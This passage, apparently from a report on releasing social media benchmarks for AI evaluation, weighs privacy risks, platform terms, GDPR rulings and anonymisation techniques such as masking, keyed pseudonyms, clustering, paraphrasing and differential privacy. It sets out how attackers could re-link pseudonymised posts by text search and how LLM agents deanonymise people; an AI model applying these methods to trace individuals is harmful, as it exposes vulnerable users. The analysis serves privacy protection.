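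These arguments are about whether a release wrongs people, which it can do without causing measurable harm. A releaser who counts only harms will miss these wrongs, but it is hard to say how much weight they deserve when most of the posts were written for strangers to read.

### Four parties who might use the data

Marginal risk depends on who is using the data, so it helps to work through some specific cases.

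| Party | Options without the release | What the release adds | Loss if the data is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker with one target | Read the profile, pay for a dossier | Deleted posts, if the target is included | Usually nothing |
| Fraudster with thousands of targets | Scrape live accounts | A cleaned and sorted list | A few thousand dollars, some skilled work |
| State agency | Legal orders, data brokers, its own collection | Deleted posts, old follow networks | Little, unless platforms refuse to cooperate |
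| Academic | Collect new data | The same test items as everyone else | Replication, sometimes the whole project |

A stalker usually gains nothing from a release, because the target is rarely in the data. A target who is in the data can still be at risk, and may have deleted an account to get away from the stalker. If the release includes verbatim text, the stalker only has to search the file for a phrase they remember to find the target's record and read the rest of it.

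A fraudster cares about cost per target. A dossier pays for itself if it raises the chance of a successful fraud by more than its cost divided by the money the fraud brings in. Victims of the "Hi Mum" scam in Australia lost an average of about A$2,260, or roughly US$1,500. At that value, a $284 investigation would have to raise the success rate by 19 percentage points, which is implausible, while a $16 investigation would have to raise it by only about one point.

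Cheap agents reduce the cost of fraud far more than a benchmark does. The benchmark mainly helps a fraudster choose whom to investigate. Investigating 13,350 people at $16 each would cost about $214,000, but investigating only the 500 with the most promising biographies would cost $8,000. An LLM could sort scraped accounts in much the same way, so the benchmark adds only a modest advantage. If it has no usernames or post IDs, the fraudster also has to find each account again before contacting anyone.

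A state agency may have better data than any benchmark, because it can order a platform to hand over records or may buy them. A research dataset adds little for an agency with these options. *Bundesregierung macht Datenkauf zum Staatsgeheimnis* (Meineck, 2025), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the German government refuses to say whether its security agencies buy from data brokers, although such purchases have no secure legal basis.

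The answer is different for a government that the platforms won't cooperate with and whose critics post from abroad under pseudonyms. It could collect their live posts like anybody else, but an old snapshot of who followed whom might reveal a network that activists have since taken apart. The chance that a particular benchmark contains such people may be small, but h could be imprisonment.

Academics lose the most if the data stays closed, because scores on newly collected posts can't be compared with the published ones. This is the strongest part of the case for release. However, most academics are willing to identify themselves and accept conditions, so they would lose much less under gated access than if the data were withheld altogether. Hosted evaluation would keep scores comparable, but it would not let anyone check the labels or study the posts.

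### Who bears the risk

Researchers get most of the benefits of a release, while the users bear nearly all of the risk, which is spread very unevenly among them.

Releasing a benchmark that models verified public figures adds relatively little risk, because so much material about them is already public that the benchmark barely helps a forger. A fake in their style can still hurt them, but they can reach a large audience to deny it.

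Pseudonymous users have much more to lose, since the release may contain the evidence that connects them to a name. Lermen and colleagues name activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers as people who depend on anonymity. For these groups, p₀ may be low because they have been careful, and h is high, so even a small rise in p₁ matters. Among Paleka and colleagues' volunteers, 27% saw a risk of serious harm. The share is probably higher in these groups, because people with dangerous secrets are unlikely to volunteer to have a dossier compiled about them.

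Being careful may not protect people for long. 爱范儿 describes a small experiment in which the team planted false clues about one volunteer, including a research paper's acknowledgment of an invented girlfriend. The agent noted that the person seemed to be leaving misleading clues on purpose. Only the girlfriend clue had any effect, and it made the agent use about 5% more of its budget.

Minors are in an even worse position. A 14-year-old is less able than an adult to judge what a post might reveal ten years later. Most large platforms allow accounts from the age of 13, and benchmarks rarely record users' ages, so their makers may not know how many children they have included. A releaser could estimate ages with a model and drop anyone who might be under 18, but the model will miss some minors, and running it means profiling every user.

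Some of the people at risk never had an account. One volunteer in the profiling study was surprised that the agent had linked them to their father, since neither had ever mentioned the connection publicly. Posts in a benchmark also mention partners, children and colleagues, and removing the account holder's name does not protect these people.

A single average for the whole benchmark can hide serious risk to a small group. If 10,000 users include 100 for whom exposure would be dangerous, and a release raises their chance of exposure by two percentage points, it can be expected to expose two of them. If the other 9,900 face almost no added risk, the average increase is only about 0.02 percentage points. A releaser should estimate the marginal risk separately for named adults, pseudonymous users and possible minors, and may find that only the data on named adults can be released.

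## Checking what the law and platform rules allow

A release that adds little risk can still break a contract or a law. This section covers the platform's terms, then EU data protection law and research ethics rules. As an example, it uses the benchmark of Davoudi and colleagues, whose underlying data pool holds 123,829 X users, their bios and about 17.6 million posts from 15 weeks.

### What X lets researchers pass on

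X's *Developer Policy* is part of the contract for anyone who uses X's official interface. It lets them pass on post IDs and user IDs but, with small exceptions, not the posts or profiles themselves. Recipients get the text by looking up the IDs on X, a process researchers call rehydrating. Without X's written permission, no recipient may get more than 1.5 million post IDs in 30 days. Recipients must agree to X's terms before they download anything, so even a list of IDs breaks the policy if people can download it without agreeing to those terms.

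Researchers began sharing tweets as IDs in about 2011. After Twitter made researchers at the University of Edinburgh withdraw a corpus of 97 million tweets, the organisers of a search contest run by the US standards agency NIST shared 16 million tweets as IDs. But *TwiBot-20* (2021), a benchmark for detecting bots, stored user IDs together with posts and profile details, and its makers put a small sample directly on GitHub.

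X's own guidance page, *Restricted use cases*, describes the exceptions differently from the policy:

| | Developer Policy | Restricted use cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full posts or profiles, by non-automated means | 500 per person per day | 50,000 per recipient per day, never in public |
| IDs shared by academics for non-commercial research | As many as the research needs, with X's written approval | Unlimited |

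At 500 a day, one recipient would need 97 years to receive the whole pool. At 50,000 a day, it would take about a year. The policy is safer to follow because, by its own terms, it is part of the contract. Neither version allows a public download of full posts, and the guidance gives a public GitHub repository as an example of what not to do.

Some of X's other rules matter more for user-level benchmarks than for most datasets:

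- **Deletion.** Anyone who stores X content must delete it when the user deletes it or makes it private, and within 24 hours if the user or X asks. A releaser can't do this for copies on other people's computers.
- **Profiling.** X bans "individual profiling" and any inference about a user's health, politics, religion or sexuality. Occupation is not on the list. An interest label such as religion comes close to it, and attribute inference as a task looks a lot like profiling.
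- **Matching.** Linking an X account to an identity outside X generally requires the user's opt-in consent, with a narrow exception for public data that people would expect someone to use this way. This rule also covers a releaser's own deanonymisation test. Testing on volunteers avoids the problem, and so does splitting one account's posts in two, because both halves are on X.
- **Training.** X forbids using its content to train a foundation or frontier model other than its own Grok. The summary in X's *Developer Agreement* is broader and covers machine learning models in general. Scoring a finished model is arguably not training, but fine-tuning one on users' replies clearly is.

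X also limits developers to the use they described when they applied, and they need X's approval for any substantive change. Turning data from a social science project into a public AI benchmark is probably such a change. Davoudi and colleagues had permission from the creators of the older dataset, but the creators can't waive X's rules.

People who scrape X without using its interface face a different contract. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms bar scraping for any purpose without written consent and set damages of $15,000 per million posts viewed in 24 hours. Under this clause, scraping the whole pool in a day would cost about $265,000, but scraping 900,000 posts a day for 20 days would not trigger it. It is unclear how far courts will enforce such terms. One trial court, a federal court in California, dismissed X's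 suit against the data company Bright Data in May 2024, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts, which copyright law leaves to the users who own them.

### Reddit and Bluesky

Reddit's Data API Terms, rewritten in 2023, let developers display users' posts but give no right to use them for other purposes, such as training an AI model, without permission from the rights holder, normally the post's author. In May 2023 Reddit also cut off Pushshift, the archive that much academic research on Reddit had relied on, for breaking its rules. A benchmark built from the old Pushshift files therefore has a weak claim to Reddit's permission, even if the files are easy to find.

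Bluesky is designed to let anyone subscribe to the live stream of public posts, and it has no limit like X's on passing them on. In March 2025 the company proposed a setting that would let users say whether they want their posts in bulk datasets, but others could ignore that request. So for a Bluesky benchmark, the law and the ethics of the release matter much more than the platform's terms.

### What sharing by ID loses

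Sharing only post IDs respects deletions but makes the research harder to repeat. In *Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets*, Tari and Iamnitchi (2026) name three obstacles to collecting posts again: limited access to the interface, removal of content by users or platforms, and samples that favour new or popular posts.

In 2018, Arkaitz Zubiaga re-collected 30 Twitter datasets totaling more than 147 million tweets. The share of tweets still available kept falling over the four years the datasets spanned. The surviving text remained fairly representative of the original, but the metadata gradually changed.

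Missing posts affect user-level benchmarks more than this suggests, because each item needs a person's whole record. If 10% of posts vanish at random, only about 4% of 30-post records survive complete (0.9³⁰). Losses cluster, though, because closing an account removes all its posts. If half the missing posts came from closed accounts, about 19% of records would survive complete. Two laboratories that rehydrate the same list a year apart would then test models on noticeably different histories.

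Every laboratory also has to pay for the posts again. On X's 2023 plan, the whole pool would cost each of them $90,000. *XSifter*, a service that licenses X data to academics, has advertised 5,000 posts for $100 and further posts at $15 per 1,000. At that price, a benchmark as large as Schwager and colleagues' would cost at most about $6,000, but the service covers only the previous 30 days, so it could supply posts for a new benchmark but not rebuild an old one. *X/Twitter*, an audit by the Brazilian university laboratory NetLab UFRJ, also names cost as the main barrier to getting X's posts. Researchers who get access through the EU's Digital Services Act follow separate rules.

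Asking users for their posts avoids most of these restrictions. *The Community Archive* (Duderstadt and Vendrov, 2026) releases the text and metadata of more than 5 million X posts from users who all opted in. X's limits probably don't apply to people who hand over their own posts, because they aren't passing on data from X's interface. However, volunteers may differ from other users.

### When posts are still personal data under the GDPR

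The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, binds organisations in the EU and outside organisations that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. A pool of 123,829 X users almost certainly includes Europeans, though a university outside the EU could argue that collecting their old posts is not monitoring.

The law covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, which explains this definition, a person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Singling a person out counts as a step towards identifying them.

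Replacing usernames with codes produces **pseudonymised data**. This is different from a pseudonymous account, where the owner chose the false name. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators, took the position that pseudonymised data remains personal data if someone could use additional information to connect it to a person (SCL, *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, 2025).

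In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice made this less absolute in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and Deloitte had no access to the key. The Court, applying a parallel law for EU institutions, decided three points:

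1. A personal opinion is information about the person who holds it. Most social media posts would qualify.
2. Coded data is not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.
3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collector knows at the time of collection. The SRB knew the names, so it should have told them about Deloitte.

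Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. Anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes the board's work to reflect the ruling in its pseudonymisation guidelines.

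This helps a releaser who sends coded data to a few known recipients. It does little for a public download of verbatim posts, because anyone can get the posts and search for their text. Reagle's searches found 38 of 41 quoted Reddit posts, so searching for the text is a reasonable means of identifying an account.

For BluePrint, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues replaced each Bluesky identifier with a code that is computed from a secret key and changes from one conversation thread to the next. Readers can't use the codes to link a user's threads, but the team can still find and delete a user's content on request. They describe the procedure as consistent with GDPR principles, which seems right. They also call the data "fully anonymized", but the posts' text is largely intact and was public on Bluesky, so the GDPR very probably still applies.

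X's terms and the GDPR also conflict. X asks researchers to share IDs, which lead straight to usernames. European law favours removing such identifiers, which leaves text that X does not let researchers publish. No public release of X data fully satisfies both unless the users have consented.

### Health, politics and "manifestly made public"

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, political opinions, religion, ethnicity, trade union membership or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Such data is unavoidable in 17.6 million posts. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

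The EU Court of Justice narrowly interprets the GDPR exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the person must have explicitly chosen to make the information accessible to an unlimited number of people. In October 2024, in *Schrems v Meta*, it held that a man who had spoken publicly about his sexual orientation had not thereby allowed Facebook to process other data about it.

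Somebody who writes "I voted Green" on a public X account arguably meets the 2023 standard. The exception does not cover what a model infers from that person's other posts, or what a user writes about a sister's illness. It also lifts only the Article 9 prohibition, so the releaser still needs a legal basis for holding the data.

Another EDPB draft from July 2026 covers web scraping to train generative AI. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) reports that collecting sensitive data incidentally is not automatically unlawful if the organisation can show concrete safeguards before, during and after training. According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the draft also covers organisations that train generative AI on datasets scraped by others. A company that trains on a released benchmark would therefore have duties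 of its own. It is less clear whether the draft would cover a company that only tests a model on the benchmark.

### Research provisions and the duty to inform

For scientific research, the GDPR lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose and lets national laws relax some of people's data rights. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* reports that the European Data Protection Board wants researchers to anonymise or pseudonymise data as the first safeguard whenever the research can still work, with only authorised people holding the pseudonymisation key. The draft also accepts "legitimate interest" as a possible legal basis, including for commercial research.

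That basis requires the processing to be necessary, which is the hardest requirement for an open release to meet. If researchers could do the same work after identifying themselves and accepting conditions, it is difficult to argue that everyone else needs the data.

Article 14 of the GDPR requires anyone who obtains personal data from a source other than the person to inform that person, normally within a month. If they plan to disclose the data, they must give notice no later than the first disclosure. Researchers can skip individual notices that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

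The exception plausibly applies to the 123,829 users. X's guidance requires a user's explicit consent before anyone sends them automated messages, and messaging everyone by hand would take about 2,060 hours at one minute each, or a year of full-time work. The exception looks much weaker for the 383 labelled users, because messaging them by hand would take less than a day.

Regulators don't always accept cost as an excuse for not telling people that their data has been collected. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined the company Bisnode about €220,000 because it had built a database of several million people from public registers and informed only the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had. More than 12,000 of those 90,000 objected. A Warsaw court later annulled the fine so that the authority could recalculate it, but agreed that the company should have informed people who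 were still in business.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, data would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor objected, partly because of the effect on pseudonymised data.

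Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation. Under an earlier compromise, which Tar (2026) describes in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the individual. That is close to what the Court had already decided.

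The European Parliament has not agreed on a position. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that its talks had paused over a split in the largest party group. The current GDPR applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Even the Commission's version would do little to help with releasing searchable posts as an open download.

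### Why US ethics boards often wave public data through

US universities review research on people under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It covers studies in which researchers interact with people or use "identifiable private information". Public posts are usually not private in this sense, so a university's review board may conclude that a study of them doesn't involve human subjects. If the board decides otherwise, a separate exemption covers the reuse of publicly available information. Either way, the study normally avoids full review.

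A review board's decision is weak evidence about harm after a release, mainly because the board decides only whether a study needs review, often before anyone has collected the data or written a release plan. Under the Common Rule, boards are also told not to count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge from a study, so a board might not consider what strangers could do with the data in five years. Harvard's board approved "Tastes, Ties, and Time", but outsiders identified the university within days of the release.

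Many companies fall outside the Common Rule because it mainly covers federally funded research and institutions that choose to apply it more widely. The US also has no general federal privacy law, and California's privacy act excludes much information that people have made public themselves.

### The checks applied to 123,829 X users

| Form of release | X's terms | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Public download of posts and bios | Clearly barred | Clearly barred without any notice to users; very hard to justify with one |
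| Open list of post and user IDs | Clearly barred, since recipients must accept X's terms first | Arguable, but the IDs lead to usernames |
| IDs sent to academics who accept X's terms | Allowed with X's written approval | Arguable, and stronger with a public notice |
| Coded posts and bios sent to academics | Barred beyond the daily limit | Arguable, and better than IDs on identifiability |
| Labels for the 383 core users | Arguable for occupation, weaker for sensitive interests | Arguable; the team could inform all 383 |
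| Scores only, with the data kept private | Arguable, since nothing leaves the team | Arguable; the team still needs a legal basis and a notice |

Without X's approval, a team would have to send each recipient the IDs for the whole pool in 12 batches over about 11 months. Approval is worth asking for even if the team expects a refusal, because a written answer settles several of the arguable entries.

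### Who enforces the rules

X enforces its own terms and can suspend or permanently revoke a developer's access, or sue. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and the EDPB coordinates them. The authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation in court. Universities act on breaches of ethics approval.

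The closest case to a benchmark release comes from Belgium. In 2018 the Brussels organisation EU DisinfoLab studied tweets about a French political scandal and put spreadsheets of the raw data online. The spreadsheets covered more than 55,000 Twitter accounts, some of which the researchers had sorted by political leaning. In January 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined the organisation €2,700 and one of its researchers €1,200. It held that the GDPR still protects public tweets, and objected in particular to publishing the data without pseudonymising it.

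Platforms have moved faster. In 2016 a Danish student published the profiles of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including their usernames and answers to intimate questions. OkCupid filed a copyright complaint, and the repository hosting the files removed them.

In November 2024, a Hugging Face employee published one million Bluesky posts with user identifiers. The employee withdrew them soon afterwards because users complained, before any enforcer had to act. Other people responded by uploading larger collections of Bluesky posts.

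## Altering the data before release

If the tests show that an attacker can link or imitate the users, the releaser can alter the data and test it again. The options below range roughly from weak protection, which leaves the benchmark almost intact, to strong protection, which leaves little to score. BluePrint, the Bluesky dataset, is the main example because it combines the first four.

### Removing identifiers

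A program searches the text for details such as email addresses and replaces each with a placeholder. Simple programs look only for fixed patterns, while better ones, such as Microsoft's free tool Presidio, also use a language model to spot names and places. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared the two approaches on résumés. Patterns alone caught 88.9% of the personal details and missed every name the program didn't know in advance, while Presidio caught them all.

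Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used Presidio on BluePrint to mask email addresses, phone numbers, card details, IP addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and links, and replaced every mention of a username. Their list doesn't include people's names, and the sample post on the dataset card discusses the investor Mark Cuban by name. Political posts would make little sense without politicians' names, but a post that names the user's sister presumably keeps her name too.

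Masking stops people from reading contact details straight out of the file. It does much less against an AI agent with web search. Wen and Li altered 143 of their synthetic interviews in several ways and had 12 model configurations try to name the person:

| Alteration | Characters changed | Average share of people named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
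| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

At least one configuration had already identified the right person in each of the 143 interviews, so the 75.1% is not a general success rate, and the differences between the rows matter more. After masking, at least one of the 12 configurations still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. People were usually identifiable from ordinary wording, such as a role combined with a project and a period of time, which contains few names to mask.

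Masking barely reduces a benchmark's usefulness, so there is no good reason to skip it. Deleting the identifying passages works much better, with a modest loss of text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which an attacking agent first finds the clues and a model then rewrites them.

### Blurring times

A releaser can round timestamps or replace them with sequence numbers. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues sorted BluePrint's messages by time and published each message's position in the sequence instead of its timestamp. This stops an attacker from using the timestamp to look up what was posted on Bluesky at that second.

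Ranks protect less once an attacker can date some of the posts, because every other post must fall between two dated ones. With 1,000 dated posts spread evenly over March 2025, the average gap would be about 45 minutes, so the ranks would hide little more than rounding to the hour does.

*Predicting Social Media User Actions* (White and Shimorina, 2025) describes a separate ranking for each cluster of users, but an example from its 25-cluster version has a rank above 8 million, more than nine times the number of actions in the largest cluster. The ranking therefore seems to run across the whole dataset, so a dated post in one cluster would help to date messages in all the others.

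White and Shimorina won a 2025 competition to predict what BluePrint's users would do next. The ranks that BluePrint gives in place of exact times were among their models' most useful inputs. For rare actions such as blocking, adding the ranks raised the average F1 score from 0.42 to 0.56. The dataset paper came out only after the competition, and they mistook the ranks for seconds. They describe one user as following an author 47 days after a post, which is impossible in data from a single month, and they calculated times of day from the ranks, which don't record them. Their predictions still worked, but a social scientist who made the same mistake could have published a false finding about how fast people react. Anyone who blurs times before releasing data should explain how in the data file itself.

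Most user-level benchmarks need timestamps only to separate older posts from newer ones, or to show that a post is newer than a model's training data. The month of each post and the order of the posts are enough for both.

### Changing pseudonyms

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that is impractical to reverse. Hashing usernames alone protects them poorly, since an attacker can hash a list of known usernames and compare the results. A keyed hash prevents this by combining each username with a secret key.

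BluePrint creates each user's pseudonym by hashing the account's identifier, the content of the thread and a 32-byte secret key. A thread here is a post, any replies to it, and one final action such as a like. Because the thread is part of the input, a user's pseudonym changes from one thread to the next.

### Whether text search defeats BluePrint's pseudonyms

No published study seems to have tried to trace the users in BluePrint by searching for their posts, so the analysis below is based on how the data is built.

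Apart from the placeholders, the posts appear to be verbatim. The sample on the dataset card is a complete post of four sentences. Searching for text like this would probably find the original while it is still online, as Reagle's searches did for most Reddit quotations. An attacker may not need a search engine, because anyone can save Bluesky's public stream of posts. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* describes one such collection of almost 300 million non-anonymised posts. That collection is older than BluePrint's posts, so it wouldn't contain them, but anyone who saved the stream in March 2025 has a record of who wrote every post.

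An attacker who has found the account can then search BluePrint for its other posts from that month, which undoes the separation that the changing pseudonyms create. The pseudonyms therefore give almost no protection to written posts that are still public.

Pseudonyms give better protection for actions that don't include text by the person acting. Only about 24% of BluePrint's 6.8 million actions include such text. The others are mostly follows and likes. A text search can't trace these to the person who made them, although it can find the post that person reacted to. Pseudonyms also help people whose posts are gone, if nobody kept a copy.

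In their entry, White and Shimorina matched identical messages across threads to see how other users had responded, which settled 22% of their predictions with 85% to 90% accuracy. They weren't trying to identify anyone, but their method shows that the text can connect threads after the pseudonyms have changed.

Tracing a post can also reveal its author's cluster to the attacker. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues gave the 25 clusters names such as "Religion", "Politics: Conspiracy Theories" and "GenZ: NSFW". They caution that these names describe a cluster's average topics and not every message in it. A hostile reader will probably ignore that caution, and being wrongly linked to conspiracy theories could hurt someone.

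Giving users a new pseudonym in each thread removes too much information for a user-level benchmark. Authorship verification needs 20 or more posts known to be by one person, and the new pseudonyms hide which posts share an author.

### Grouping users

BluePrint sorts social media users into clusters of at least 10. It averages the embeddings of each user's posts, quotes and reposts, then groups users with similar averages. Its four versions range from 2 to 1,000 clusters. Models imitate a cluster, so nobody has to build a model that imitates a named individual.

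The minimum cluster size of 10 users offers less protection than it seems to, because the file still contains each person's own posts. Grouping only limits how much the cluster label narrows the search. Identifying one of 236,331 users takes 17.9 bits of information, and knowing that someone belongs to a cluster of 10 provides 14.5 of them. Most clusters are much larger, and the average is 236 users even in the finest version. But the four versions appear to contain the same threads, so an attacker could combine a user's four labels, and fewer than 10 people may share that combination.

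Small clusters can also fail to hide a prolific member. One cluster in the finest version has 25 users who wrote 61 posts in total. If one of them wrote most of the posts, a model trained on the cluster would largely imitate that person. A releaser should therefore cap each user's share of the posts as well as set a minimum number of users.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues tested how human their models sounded by showing people a real post next to a generated one and asking which was the AI's, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 56.0% of the time for the best model fine-tuned on BluePrint, compared with 71.9% for the best model without that training.

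One weakness of the test is that the team did not separate people from automated accounts when collecting the data. In the printed example pair, the "human" post is a football score that reads like an automatic update, so some of the models may have been learning to sound like bots. Even so, the gain from fine-tuning is large. The team trained the tuned models, which are based on the small Qwen2.5-7B, on one graphics card in 3 to 23 hours.

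Grouping protects individuals from imitation, but it doesn't stop anyone from building convincing bots. Someone who wants to flood an election debate with fake supporters doesn't need them to sound like a specific person, and a cluster of real supporters is better training material than any one account. The team released the data but not the models, which helps little because anyone with the data can repeat the training. Such bots might still be identifiable by their likes and follows, because tuning hardly improved the models' ability to predict actions. Their F1 score was 0.34 to 0.35, compared with 0.33 to 0.34 without tuning.

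### Paraphrasing posts

Rewording a post defeats a search for its exact text. In Wen and Li's test, rewording also lowered the share of people that agents could name from 62.0% to 45.9%. But rewording posts one at a time fails when the attacker has many posts by the same person, as in every user-level benchmark.

*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) measured re-identification with 250 Reddit users who had posted about poverty and financial hardship. Each user had two sets of posts, which the attacker tried to match. With eight unaltered posts per set, the right user was always among the attacker's top eight candidates.

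Their remedy is to choose the rewrites together. The method works like this:

1. One model reduces each post to its main points, and a second writes several new versions from them.
2. A program discards the half that sound most like the original author.
3. For each post, the program picks the version that makes the user's whole set hardest to link.

The program does the last step by minimising, for each candidate version c,

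L(c) = α × s_partner(c) − (1 − α) × s_crowd(c)

where s_partner is the similarity between the user's two sets, s_crowd is the similarity to the nearest sets by other users, and α weights the two. A low value means that the user's sets look unlike each other and much like other people's.

The attacker did no better than guessing with one post per set, but the protection was only partial with 16. In a parallel test on 250 bloggers, the right author was in the top eight 61% of the time, compared with 84% and 94% for two older methods that rewrite each post separately. Guessing would give 3%. Ma and colleagues also found the method less effective on very short posts, because a tweet has little left to vary once its links and hashtags are removed. This seriously limits the method's use for benchmarks built on X.

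Ma and colleagues acknowledge that making users resemble one another may lead an attacker to link the text to the wrong person. As Wen and Li put it, this moves the harm to somebody else.

Replacing personal details with false ones was the most effective method in Wen and Li's table. It prevented all 12 configurations from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some reasoning models detected the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. If someone does trace an altered record, the false details also become untrue statements about an identifiable person. Anyone who releases data altered this way should disclose it prominently.

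### Generating synthetic users

A releaser can also have a model write new posts and publish only those. How much this protects users depends on the input the model is given.

**Copying real posts one by one.** Jangra, De and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, wanted to share posts in which people disclose personal facts. Their sources were 400 of the most active members of a Reddit forum for LGBT people. Three small open models each rewrote the annotated posts as different stories with similar kinds of disclosure, yielding about 2,900 synthetic posts after filtering. The team ran three tests:

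- **Equivalent results.** They trained a classifier to recognise 19 kinds of personal information. Its F1 was 0.85 on the original posts and between 0.85 and 0.89 on the synthetic ones. The team split each dataset into training and test parts, so the classifiers trained on synthetic posts seem to have faced only synthetic posts in the test. This doesn't show that they would work on real ones.
- **Unlinkability.** They searched Google for each synthetic post and compared it with the Reddit pages among the top ten results. Similarity was low, and they discarded the 50 or so posts that came too close.
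- **Indistinguishability.** They asked 100 people to pick the human post out of sets of two, three and four. People were right 54%, 34% and 30% of the time, against 50%, 33% and 25% for guessing (p = 0.51).

Unlinkability is the weak point, because a Google search tests only whether the wording has changed. Jangra and colleagues had told the models to keep each post's style, and the style similarity to the originals was 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. An attacker who compares writing styles might link posts much more successfully than a Google search does.

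Tari and Iamnitchi ran that kind of attack on synthetic Instagram posts. They trained a model on about 116,000 posts by 132 Dutch influencers, and it identified the author of a real post 81% of the time. Then they had three LLMs write synthetic versions of a sample of the posts. In one condition the LLMs imitated example posts, and in the other they rewrote posts in the style of a 20th-century author such as Virginia Woolf.

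| LLM | Author named, imitating examples | Author named, literary style |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 22.2% |

Random guessing among 132 authors would be right less than 1% of the time. Gemini's imitations were matched to their authors most often and also kept the most of the original topics and hashtags. The literary style made authors harder to identify with two of the three models, but it removed emojis and changed the mood of many posts.

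These rates are also for single posts. Suppose an attacker has 30 synthetic posts for one user, names the right author for 20% of them, and spreads the wrong guesses evenly over the other 131 authors. The attacker would name the right author about six times and each of the others 0.2 times on average. Real mistakes would cluster on a few similar authors, so the right author's lead would be smaller, but a 20% success rate per post can still identify most users in a benchmark.

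Inventing posts around real facts can still leave people identifiable. GPT-5.4-mini wrote every word of Wen and Li's interviews, and human judges couldn't tell them from real ones (49.3% correct). The best five configurations still identified the real person behind 47% to 48% of the interviews because the facts were real, so Wen and Li withhold the interviews.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 50 users and 500 posts, all made up. An LLM wrote a hidden profile of 28 attributes for each user, and later steps produced posts and images that hint at those attributes. Human annotators then corrected the images and removed accidental identifiers. Raters gave the profiles between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5 for authenticity.

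Accounts invented by an LLM are the safest kind of synthetic data, since they belong to no real person. They work well for testing attribute inference because the right answers are set when the accounts are created. They are much less useful for testing imitation, because a model that writes like an invented user has only matched another model's idea of a person. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) lists known faults of populations that LLMs generate: they can leave out groups, repeat stereotypes and vary less than real people do. A benchmark made this way would probably lack the odd habits that make real individuals hard to imitate.

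### Adding noise with differential privacy

All the methods so far rest on tests against known attacks, and a better attack may overturn the result. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

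Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, the output would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody is in the data, a release with ε = 1 can raise that to at most about 2.7%, ignoring δ. With ε = 8 the limit is 97%, which guarantees very little.

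To produce private text, a team fine-tunes a language model on the users' posts, limits how much each example can change the model at each step, and adds random noise to every change. It then publishes text that the model generates. Tari and Iamnitchi summarise earlier results in which private models lost 2% to 3% of their accuracy on standard language tasks, and private synthetic customer reviews were 2% to 4% less useful for training classifiers. The loss can be much larger when the dataset is small or unbalanced.

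Tasks such as judging whether a review is positive concern patterns that many writers share, whereas a user-level benchmark concerns individual people. Suppose a verification model recognises a user in a release 90% of the time if the user's posts went into it, and 1% of the time if they didn't. Differential privacy then requires e^ε to be at least 90, so ε is at least about 4.5. A release that makes its users easier to recognise must therefore have a weaker privacy guarantee.

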